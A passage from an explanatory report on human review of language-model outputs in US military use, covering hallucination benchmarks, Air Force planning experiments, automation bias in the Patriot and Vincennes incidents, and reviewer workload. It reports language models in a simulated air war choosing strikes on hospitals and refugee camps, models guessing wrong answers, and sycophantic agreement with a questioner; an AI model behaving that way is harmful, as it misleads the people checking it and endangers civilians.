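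Supporters of legislation argue that Congress should set the limits itself. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and companies would not each have to negotiate the same terms. Without a statute, a supplier's refusal restricts only its own product. Anthropic kept to its two conditions, for example, and GenAI.mil's users had Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok instead.

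## How accurate the models are on military tasks and what a human reviewer adds

Requiring a person to check a model's output is worth the effort only if the output is wrong often enough to matter and the person can tell when it is wrong. Both the error rate and the reviewer's ability to spot errors depend on the kind of mistake.

### Three kinds of error

The brigade's summary of the river crossing could go wrong in three ways. It could contain a false claim, such as that the bridge bears 70 tonnes when no report gives a figure. It could contain outdated information, such as Monday's report of a sound bridge after Wednesday's report of a cracked span. Or its facts could be correct and current but its recommendation poor, such as sending the whole column across in daylight within range of enemy guns, even if the bridge would hold.

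An analyst who has only the text is most likely to catch the poor recommendation, because the text contains both the facts and the plan. Catching it takes experience, and the analyst will miss it if the summary omits a relevant fact, such as the guns. The analyst can spot a false fact only if it contradicts another sentence or something they already know. Nothing in the text shows that a fact is outdated. Officials' argument that human reviewers add context is mostly about facts that are outdated or don't fit the situation, but public tests mostly measure false facts and the quality of recommendations.

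### How often models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of whether models know facts and recognise when they do not. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

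Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4 percent, at particular settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), even though only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. GenAI.mil offers both Gemini and ChatGPT, so two people who ask the same question on the portal could run quite different risks of getting a wrong answer.

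The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of all its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, and its answers to the other 9 percent were partial or missing. Its hallucination rate was about 57 percent (12 out of 21), but roughly one in eight of its definite answers was false. A model can also keep its rate down by declining most questions, which may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8 percent.

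The companies' ranking can change within months. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported guessing rates of 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The firm has since changed the questions, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the autumn ones. Still, an officer who learned in spring that Google's model guessed more than Anthropic's would have been out of date by autumn.

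These results are only a rough guide to military use. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software. They also test recall, whereas a headquarters can give its model documents to search. The versions on military networks may also differ from the ones the firm tested, in age, settings or the instructions that the Pentagon or the supplier has added.

People make factual mistakes too, but they seem to have a better sense of when they might be wrong. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live contests in which teams of people and models received increasingly easy clues to an answer and tried to give it as early as possible. The contests produced 1,749 records of timing, accuracy and confidence. The people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated, meaning their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The models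 date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may have changed. If it persists, it matters in a headquarters, where a captain who is unsure about a bridge can tell the colonel, who can send someone to look.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and military staff drew up "courses of action". These are outline plans that set out, for example, which way a bomber should approach and what refuelling and jamming it needs.

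In the second experiment, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams without it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. After only two weeks of development, it was about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a reviewer would have to find 1,800 invalid plans in a batch of 6,000.

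Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that, "for the foreseeable future", a person would still need to check that every plan was viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts this with the Air Force's press release, in which a colonel said that teamwork between people and machines was "no longer theoretical".

In the third experiment, held in Las Vegas that September, six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

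The Air Force did not publish the number of plans, so 97 percent could mean 34 out of 35 or 970 out of 1,000. It also compared the best tool with people in general and gave no validity figures for the other tools.

Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Participants worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under stress. The company behind the best tool had standardised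 all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative sections into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The experiment is good evidence that software can outperform stressed staff on unfamiliar problems when someone has prepared complete data for it. It is much weaker evidence of how software performs when an important fact is missing. If the 20 pages had described a cracked bridge as sound, the software and the staff would both have planned to use it, and a judge relying on the same pages would have approved both plans. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but a model that uses a briefing faithfully can still be wrong if the briefing is inaccurate or incomplete.

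The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff had to announce airfield closures and delays themselves. In a real operation, a planner who had just heard that an airfield was closed could reject a plan that looked valid from the data alone.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This suggests that people can improve the drafts. However, judging whether staff and software together did better than the software alone would require scores for the revised plans, which the Air Force did not publish.

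### Models that choose targets

A feasible plan can still be unlawful or cruel. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested for this by having language models play countries in a simulated air war. Each simulation had six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Of the 15 possible strikes, five were on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

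| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

In a simulation, six countries could each take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 actions. Civilian strikes therefore made up at least about 1.4 percent of LLaMA-3.1's actions. A human planner who proposed bombing a hospital once in every hundred suggestions would be dismissed. The choice of model mattered more than the region. LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes, in the statistical sense, while GPT-4o's count was not clearly different from either.

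The models also recommended more destructive strikes as the war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on three past attacks of the same kind, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. An officer who tested a model only on the opening of a crisis would have underestimated the harm its later recommendations might cause.

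The study has important limits. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The casualty values are useful only for comparing models. Drinkall did not have people play the same game, so the results don't show whether officers would have chosen better. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and armed forces may adapt models before using them for planning.

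A reviewer could easily have caught the worst of these recommendations, because the list labelled the hospital as a hospital. In the warehouse case, the captain sees only a warehouse because the model omitted the message about the clinic. The dual-use strikes are harder to judge even with accurate labels. Whether a strike on a bridge is lawful depends on what it would achieve and whom it would endanger, which a reviewer can't tell from the target's name.

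### Grading thousands of outputs from a sample

Experts cannot grade every result when a model is tested on thousands of cases. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a solution for banks, called HCAT, which the Mack Institute report held up as an example for military tools. HCAT is designed for systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents.

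1. Evaluators sort the documents by topic, take a sample from each topic and have a language model write test questions about them.
2. Software scores the system's answers, for example on how well the documents support them.
3. Experts grade a sample of the same answers.
4. Evaluators fit a regression, a curve that converts a machine score into the probability that an expert would accept the answer.
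5. They apply the curve to the answers that no expert has read.

Sudjianto and colleagues prefer to score a model's output by measuring similarity in meaning rather than by using a second language model to evaluate it, because the second model might share the first one's misconceptions.

Suppose the brigade tests its summarising tool on 10,000 old cases. Experts grade 300 summaries: 100 with a machine score of 0.3, 100 with 0.6 and 100 with 0.9. They accept 17, 69 and 96 of them respectively. The following curve fits these results closely, where *s* is the machine score and *p* the probability that an expert would accept the summary:

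*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 8*s*))

For a summary with a score of 0.75, the curve gives a probability of about 0.88 that experts would accept it. If 1,000 of the ungraded summaries have that score, the brigade can estimate, without having anyone read them, that experts would reject about 120.

A further stage, called conformal prediction, picks out the answers that a person should review. Experts grade a second sample, and evaluators calculate the gap between each probability and the expert's verdict. If the curve gave a summary a 0.88 probability of being acceptable, the gap is 0.12 if the expert accepted it and 0.88 if the expert rejected it. If 90 percent of the gaps are no larger than 0.6, the method keeps any verdict with a probability of at least 0.4. For a summary at 0.88, only "acceptable" qualifies. For one at 0.5, both verdicts qualify, so it goes to a person. In this example, people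 would review summaries with machine scores between about 0.45 and 0.55, which is a better use of their time than reading summaries at random.

The bridge summary would probably not be among them. Monday's report fully supports it, so it might score 0.9. Experts who checked it only against the report it cites would also accept it, and the curve would then repeat their mistake thousands of times. To prevent this, graders would have to read all forty reports in every sampled case. For 300 cases that is 12,000 reports, or 200 hours at a minute each. An army could do that much work once before releasing a tool, but an analyst could not do it every evening.

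Conformal prediction also assumes that new cases resemble the graded ones, which is less safe to assume in war than in banking. If an enemy began moving rockets in ambulances, the old grades would be a poor guide to the new reports, and the brigade would need to grade a new sample.

### When a reviewer makes the result better or worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments predate the models now in use, but the pattern fits Nguyen's experience of building on a draft. It gives less reason to expect a benefit when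 an officer only approves or rejects a finished recommendation.

The reason is partly arithmetic, because reviewers can spoil correct outputs as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 outputs, and a reviewer corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct outputs. Five errors disappear and about two new ones arise, which leaves seven. Now suppose a better model makes only 3 errors in 100. The same reviewer corrects one or two of them and still adds about two, so the total rises slightly. In general, review improves accuracy only if

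*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. As models improve, *e* falls, and a reviewer has to become more selective about when to step in. Reviewers who trust a model too readily have the opposite problem, a low *c*.

Planners like those in the third Air Force experiment, whose own plans were valid less than half the time, should therefore hesitate to replace the best tool's plan with their own. But they can still be right to reject it. Judging a plan is often easier than devising one, and a planner who knows that an airfield has closed can easily spot a plan that depends on it. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, by contrast, overrode their combat system's correct identification without having any better information than the system had.

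In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a case in which human judgment failed for lack of information. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. None of those inputs revealed the mistake, and neither experience nor trust in the soldiers made up for that.

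Ramos thinks software that combines sensor feeds and flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting machines decide whom to kill in close combat. Ramos points out that a figure at a window might be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire, and that soldiers judge which by reading behaviour and social cues as well as shapes. This plausibly describes what people can add, though the incident itself better supports giving them another source of information.

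Some errors are also more serious than others, so a reviewer who stops a strike on a clinic can be worth having even if the delay from review lets several real targets escape.

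## Whether reviewers notice when an output is wrong

A reviewer can stop a strike on a clinic only by noticing that the recommendation is wrong. Automation bias leads people to accept bad automated advice, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice in favour of their own judgment, even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

### Errors of commission and omission

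Automation bias usually takes one of two forms, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong instruction from the system, as the captain would by proposing the warehouse as a target after the model wrongly reported rockets there. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The captain would make this error by never asking about patients because the model left out the message about the clinic. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because there is no false sentence on the screen to question.

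Automation bias can do serious harm even in office work. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches after a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, showed money missing. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people had stolen money than that the software was wrong.

Algorithm aversion gets less attention, perhaps because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, as Kahn and colleagues note in their West Point study. If a planner ignores a sound recommendation and sends a convoy by a slower road, few people will trace the delay to the ignored advice.

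### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains what happened to the Tornado. As the plane descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the crew. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

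The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. A later Army study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), reported that a general had complained of the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, an Army psychologist, put much of the blame on earlier decisions. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this never reached the operators' training, which relied on rote drills. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

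The crews also had a statistical reason to doubt an alarm. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft during the campaign and nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. The two mistaken shootings amounted to only about one in 20,000 flights, but because enemy missiles were so rare, those mistakes made up 2 of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired on. A reviewer who knows only that a system is rarely wrong can therefore trust its alarms too much.

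Trusting the system also had benefits. None of the nine missiles caused any damage, and a crew that hesitated over a real one might have let it through. The Board thought the largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

Automation bias explains only part of the accident. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot crew had not loaded a second set of identification codes, and the communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. A more sceptical crew would have had reason to wait but few ways to identify the object. American investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*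 (2004).

In at least one of the 2003 incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and approved the wrong target. Hawley later concluded, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### The USS Vincennes

Writers on automation often treat the American cruiser's destruction of an Iranian airliner in July 1988 as the opposite case. Kahn and colleagues believe the crew overrode a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports a more limited version. In an endorsement of the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had collected accurate data, but that it "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft.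 The crew misread or overlooked data that should have made them doubt that the plane was attacking, but they had no identification of it as an airliner from Aegis to override.

*The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), reconstructs the mistakes that led a cruiser to shoot down an airliner, killing nearly 300 people. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had left, and attached it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the plane was late and the timetable involved two time zones. The captain then asked for an update on track number 4474, but the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending far away. The crew told him that the aircraft was descending, which was true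 of the American jet, but the cruiser's own radar showed the airliner climbing. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, while his ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats.

The same incident also involved too much trust in technology. On a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, Commander David Carlson correctly judged that the plane was a civilian airliner. He assumed that the cruiser's more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture, so he did not pass on his judgment. Similarly, in a headquarters that uses a language model, an analyst who remembers hearing about a clinic might keep quiet, assuming that a system with 6,000 documents must already have taken it into account.

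Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that before the accidents, the Army had encouraged Patriot crews to rely on automation, while the Navy had taught Aegis crews to rely on human judgment. Both approaches failed under pressure. Telling all crews to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would not have prevented both accidents. The crews needed to know when the system was likely to be wrong, and they needed time to check whether it was.

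### The nine-country and West Point experiments

Experiments can measure how often people mishandle advice. Accident investigations leave this unknown because they don't cover the many times a crew handles advice correctly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

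People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge feel confident but don't know enough to recognise the technology's limits. The figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how well they judged its advice, because changing an answer was right whenever it corrected a mistake.

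Kahn and colleagues repeated this experiment with West Point cadets in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part in return for a very small amount of course credit. The study compared them with 702 members of the public from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

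| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which the respondent switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the third row are higher than the percentages above them because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. With these adjustments, the cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The margins of error are fairly wide, at about 4 to 12 percent for cadets and 15 to 21 percent for the public, but do not overlap.

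Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the description did not help cadets choose correctly. Officers who respond to such descriptions could be misled if a supplier or the Pentagon exaggerated how well it had tested a tool.

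The last row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so these must include many in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. They counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched answers, so a cadet who was right from the start and received correct advice seems to have been counted as rejecting it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that cadets may have kept their answers out of confidence instead of distrust, but they still conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias, which the published figures do not establish.

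### What the cadets' results can and cannot tell a commander

The West Point result is encouraging about future officers, but military training is only one possible explanation. The cadets knew more about AI and were much more skilled at the task, whereas the public's practice score of 52 percent was barely better than chance. West Point also selects its students. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

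The survey respondents were not in danger, either. The crew of the *Vincennes* had trained on Aegis for a year, including simulated combat, but had never experienced the psychological pressure of a real battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. A cadet filling in a twelve-minute survey is under much less pressure than that crew was even in its simulations. The experiment also measured only errors of commission. Respondents could not revise their answers in rounds without advice, so the researchers could not tell whether people became careless when an expected warning failed to appear.

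The advice was also much simpler than a language model's summary. Respondents had to judge a single claim, that an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and in the easier rounds they could compare it with a picture. Wood and colleagues' warning about generalising across types of military AI applies here. A two-page summary may contain forty claims, and the analyst must first suspect an error and then find it. The summary also affects what the analyst thinks about, because the model selects which facts to include and which to put first. An analyst with forty unread reports is closer to the position of respondents in the harder rounds, where the researchers hid one of the three features completely. They left those rounds out of the main analysis because respondents could not always check the advice.

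A chatbot can also adapt its advice to the person who is supposed to check it. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings can make it agree too readily, which is called sycophancy. Suppose the captain has doubts about the warehouse and asks, "The rockets are still there, aren't they?" A sycophantic model will tend to say yes, and the captain may take this as a second opinion. It is safer to ask, "What evidence suggests that the warehouse is no longer in military use?" because this does not reveal what the captain hopes to hear. Even then, the captain needs an independent source.

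### Why a more accurate model may get less scrutiny

People tend to watch a reliable system less closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked two hundred summaries without finding an error has reason to think that checking the next one is probably unnecessary.

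*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, claims that "nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing" and that the reviewer's skills fade until meaningful supervision is impossible. Experience with other automated systems makes this plausible. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in 2016 Tesla's president tested the company's driver-assistance system and admitted missing motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. They also describe concerns that automation has left some airline pilots less able to fly by hand in an emergency.

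Suppose a brigade replaces an older model with a better one, and its analysts become less alert.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Share of errors that analysts catch | 70% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 70 | 6 |
| Errors left | 30 (3%) | 14 (1.4%) |

The brigade is better off with the newer model, although its analysts miss most of the remaining errors. Even if they caught none, 20 errors would get through in every 1,000 outputs, down from 30 with the older model. But a smaller improvement in accuracy could leave the brigade worse off. If the new model were wrong 5 percent of the time and analysts caught 30 percent of its errors, 35 would get through, five more than before.

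Analysts may also catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves, even if they review just as carefully, because the remaining errors are harder to notice. For example, a better model may stop inventing regulations but still miss a report about a cracked bridge.

These figures are a problem for the Pentagon's rule that users must verify everything. Reading 1,000 outputs removes 70 errors with the older model and six with the newer one. It is still fair to hold users responsible for what they sign, but fear of blame does little to make people look for errors they do not expect to find. It would make more sense for analysts to concentrate on the few statements that could get someone killed.

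Officials who want rapid adoption can point out that the better model reduced errors more than the reviewers did, but they cannot assume that reviewers will stay as vigilant as before. Testing the model alone would show its error rate falling fivefold, from 10 percent to 2 percent, while the errors that reached the commander only roughly halved. Testers would have to include the analysts to discover this difference.

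Critics of nominal review could reply that reviewers missed 14 of the newer model's 20 errors, so an analyst's approval is weak evidence that a particular output is right. This is a good reason not to present approval as a strong safeguard, but a weaker one for banning the newer model, since fewer errors remain after review than with the older model, unless the 14 include far more serious mistakes. Supporters of legislation have a different problem because both arrangements would satisfy a law that only required a person to review each output. Congress could see the difference if the law required the Pentagon to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

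### What might make reviewers more alert

One possible remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the machine's advice, so that they have something to compare it with. Every respondent in the nine-country and West Point experiments did this, so there was no comparison group to show whether it helped. An early judgment can also mislead people. The crew of the *Vincennes* decided early that the plane was a fighter and then misinterpreted later information. And an analyst who had to reach a judgment on forty reports before opening the summary would no longer need the summary. It would take less work for reviewers to write down beforehand what would make the strike wrong, such as civilians in the building, and then search the original files for it.

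Better displays can help, depending on what they show. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti favour designs that prompt people to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A row of twelve citations under the warehouse recommendation might therefore reassure the captain without prompting him to check it properly. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs suggested that Aegis show "ascending" or "descending" on its large screen, so that crews would not have to work this out under fire. A summarising tool could similarly show the date of the newest report on the bridge beside the claim that the bridge can carry tanks, so that the analyst would see that the claim relied on Monday's report and that there was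 a newer one from Wednesday.

The evidence for training is mixed. The West Point cadets did well, but the Patriot crews had completed training that taught them the wrong habits. The nine-country results suggest that a short introduction to AI could also make cautious beginners overconfident. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course. It is still a reason to spend less of a course on what the tools can do and more on examples of their mistakes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification when a system changes. This would be hard for GenAI.mil, given its 30-day deadline for new models.

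The content of the training seems to matter more than its length. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board called for exercises with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley). For an intelligence section, such an exercise might include a summary with real citations and one outdated fact. Analysts who missed the outdated fact would learn what that kind of error looks like, which they could not learn from being told to verify outputs.

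Supervisors could go further and plant errors in everyday work. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. Planting errors in 80 of every 1,000 outputs would raise the apparent error rate of the brigade's newer model from 2 percent to about 10 percent. If the analysts then became as alert as they had been with the older model and caught 70 percent of errors, they would miss 6 of the 20 real errors instead of 14. Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy gives some reason to expect an improvement, but it does not show that the analysts would become this alert.

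Planted errors would also let commanders measure directly how many mistakes their analysts catch, which they cannot do with real errors that nobody has noticed. But planted errors could teach analysts to distrust correct outputs, so supervisors would have to count false alarms as well. They would also have to reliably remove every planted error before anyone acted on it. In live targeting, one missed error could send a missile to the wrong building, so this method is safer in exercises and routine paperwork.

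## Whether checking can keep pace with more than a million users

A commander can test one section's checking by planting errors in its paperwork and counting how many the analysts catch. But the Pentagon has to rely on checks by well over a million people, most of whose work it never examines. Each new user is also a new reviewer, which makes the total checking time more manageable. Outputs that take far longer to check than to produce are a harder problem, as are mistakes that reach thousands of people at once.

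### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose 1.5 million users each produce five outputs a day and spend three minutes checking each one. That makes 7.5 million outputs and 375,000 hours of checking a day, which is a full day's work for about 47,000 people. If 2 percent of the outputs contain a serious error and users catch 80 percent of those, they catch 120,000 errors a day and miss 30,000.

All of these numbers are assumptions. Emil Michael's figure of 1.5 million probably counts everyone who had tried GenAI.mil by June 2026, and the rest are guesses that show how the calculation works:

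hours of checking = *N* × *k* × *t* / 60

errors that get through = *N* × *k* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of users, *k* the number of outputs each user produces per day, *t* the minutes each check takes, *e* the share of outputs with a serious error, and *c* the share of those errors that users catch.

Five outputs per user a day is probably much too high. CDO Magazine (2026) cites an official post from May that counted 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each since the launch in December. That is roughly 350,000 prompts a day across the department, a twentieth of the assumed volume. Graham reported more than two million users in a single week in September, so use may have grown since May.

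| Assumption changed | Hours of checking a day | Serious errors that get through a day |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 375,000 | 30,000 |
| Half a million users a day | 125,000 | 10,000 |
| 350,000 outputs a day in total | 17,500 | 1,400 |
| One-minute checks that catch only half the errors | 125,000 | 75,000 |
| Users catch 95% of errors | 375,000 | 7,500 |
| Users catch 30% of errors | 375,000 | 105,000 |
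| Serious errors in 0.1% of outputs | 375,000 | 1,500 |
| Serious errors in 10% of outputs | 375,000 | 150,000 |

Doubling the number of users, the outputs per user or the error rate has the same effect on the number of errors that get through, so the most important assumption is the one that could be furthest from the truth. The Pentagon can count users and prompts, but the rate of serious errors is much less certain. It might be below one in a thousand for routine emails and one in ten for summaries of conflicting intelligence reports. The next most uncertain figure is the share of errors that users catch. This depends partly on how long they spend checking, so an office that tells staff to check faster may save hours but let more errors through.

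Spread over 1.5 million people, 375,000 hours is only 15 minutes each. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites analysts who found that AI saves workers up to an hour a day, so most users could probably spare the time.

Some outputs take much longer than average to check, though. Suppose 90 percent need half a minute, 9 percent need five minutes, and 1 percent need forty minutes because, as with the bridge summary, someone has to read forty reports. The total falls to 162,500 hours, but that last 1 percent accounts for 50,000 of them. Those 50,000 hours would also fall on relatively few people. An intelligence analyst, whose mistakes are among those that matter most, would spend three hours and twenty minutes a day checking five such summaries.

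### When thousands of users get the same wrong answer

If 1,000 supply officers look up a fuel planning figure in a manual, a few will misread it, in different ways and on different days. But most of them could make the same mistake in the same week if they all ask the same model and it gives an outdated figure.

Officers who all rely on the same model may make no more errors on average than officers working independently, but their errors can occur together. If each officer has an independent 2 percent chance of getting the fuel figure wrong, about 20 of the 1,000 units will plan with too little, and their neighbours can lend them some. If there is instead a 2 percent chance that the model leads every officer to the wrong figure, the average is still 20, but usually no unit runs short and occasionally all 1,000 do, leaving none with fuel to lend.

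No single reviewer can see this pattern, because each officer sees only one answer. An officer who calls a colleague to check the figure may hear it repeated and take this as confirmation, without knowing that the colleague asked the same model. Officers who spot the mistake will probably correct their own plan and carry on, so forty of them could fix it separately while the other 960 units kept using the wrong number.

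For almost nine months, every GenAI.mil user relied on Gemini. Vincent reported that ChatGPT and Grok have since joined it. Two officers who ask the same question are now more likely to get different answers, which gives them a reason to check the manual. But different models can still make the same error, for example if they all search the same outdated document.

When the same mistake recurs across many users, a single correction can reach all of them, but someone first has to collect the mistakes and notice that they match. Public affairs staff must already report strange outputs along with the prompts that produced them. Extending that duty to other users would let a central team count repeated mistakes, provided that reporting took seconds and the team had enough people to read the reports.

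### Reports to Congress

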